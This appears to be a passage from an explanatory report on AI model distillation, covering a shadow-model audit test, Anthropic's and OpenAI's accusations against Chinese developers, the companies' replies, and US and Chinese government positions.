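Chen and Du used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the starting point for the suspects and shadows. One question barely separated the distilled models from the independent ones, but 500 questions together separated them perfectly.

With 50 shadows in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. A suspect gets that value when it predicts the teacher's reasoning better than all 50 independent shadows. This does not mean the developer has a 2 per cent chance of being innocent. An owner who tested 50 innocent models this way would expect about one to get a p-value that low.

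The p-value also depends on the shadows being a fair comparison. Chen and Du assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the auditor, which an outsider can rarely know. If the procedures differed, the suspect could beat the independent shadows for reasons unrelated to the teacher. It might also beat them if it had learned from another model with a similar style of reasoning, a case the study did not test.

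The method also assumes that the logged questions were in the suspect's training data. If the developer collected the answers but used few of them, the test could miss the connection. Within these limits, the test could connect logged queries to a finished model, which the logs alone cannot do.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the developers had used resellers to get around that restriction.

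| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Basis for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, replies that avoid censored subjects | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
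| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

The teacher's owner can use metadata to help identify who sent the prompts, and the content of the prompts to infer why. For example, ordinary customers have little reason to send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But neither kind of evidence establishes that a developer trained a particular released model on the teacher's answers.

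The MiniMax case comes closest, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Collecting training data is a likely explanation, but Anthropic did not report testing the finished MiniMax model for Claude's influence. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic published totals and an approximation of one prompt, but not the logs.

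The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student learned. DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained on those grades would learn from Claude's judgement without being trained on its prose, so a test for Claude's style or a text watermark could easily miss that the model had learned from Claude.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the alleged activity involved 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks.

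### OpenAI's statements and the replies

OpenAI's first claims also concerned access to its models. In a February memo, the company said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used methods to get around its restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its new model, Kimi K3, on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its models, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

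The accused companies have said little in response. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run *Global Times* when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. DeepSeek said earlier that OpenAI's answers had reached DeepSeek-V3 through ordinary web pages, but that explanation concerned a different model and a different teacher.

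The clearest public evidence of training comes from papers by Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

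These papers show that the models they describe learned from OpenAI's models, because the people who trained those models reported it, but not that any company's main released models learned from the queries in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs.

### Ordinary practice or copying without safeguards

Both sides accept that distillation is normal. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The dispute is therefore mainly about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but breaking those terms is not automatically a crime, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal.

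Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This weakens Anthropic's moral position but does not affect the accuracy of its account records.

ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Distilling a rival's model may therefore be avoidable, even if it is common.

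The case against unauthorised distillation is partly about safety. Anthropic argues that students made this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that releasing their weights spreads the danger. OpenAI's memo made a similar argument. Before-and-after tests have found that students can lose safeguards, but this also happened when researchers distilled models openly. Permission from the teacher's owner does not prevent the loss, and a developer without permission can still add its own safety training. Anthropic offered no safety measurements of the three developers' models, so its argument is a reason to test them but does not show how they would behave.

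The other part of the case is strategic. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the practice as one way for Chinese developers to make up for the computing power they lack because of US export controls. Sources disagree about how much it has helped. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

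### The positions of governments

The US government has adopted the companies' accusations and added its own. In April 2026, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

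The agencies claim more than a record of queries can establish. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their description of distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Proving this claim about training for a particular model would take evidence from the model itself or its developer.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

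Officials had been less absolute in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.
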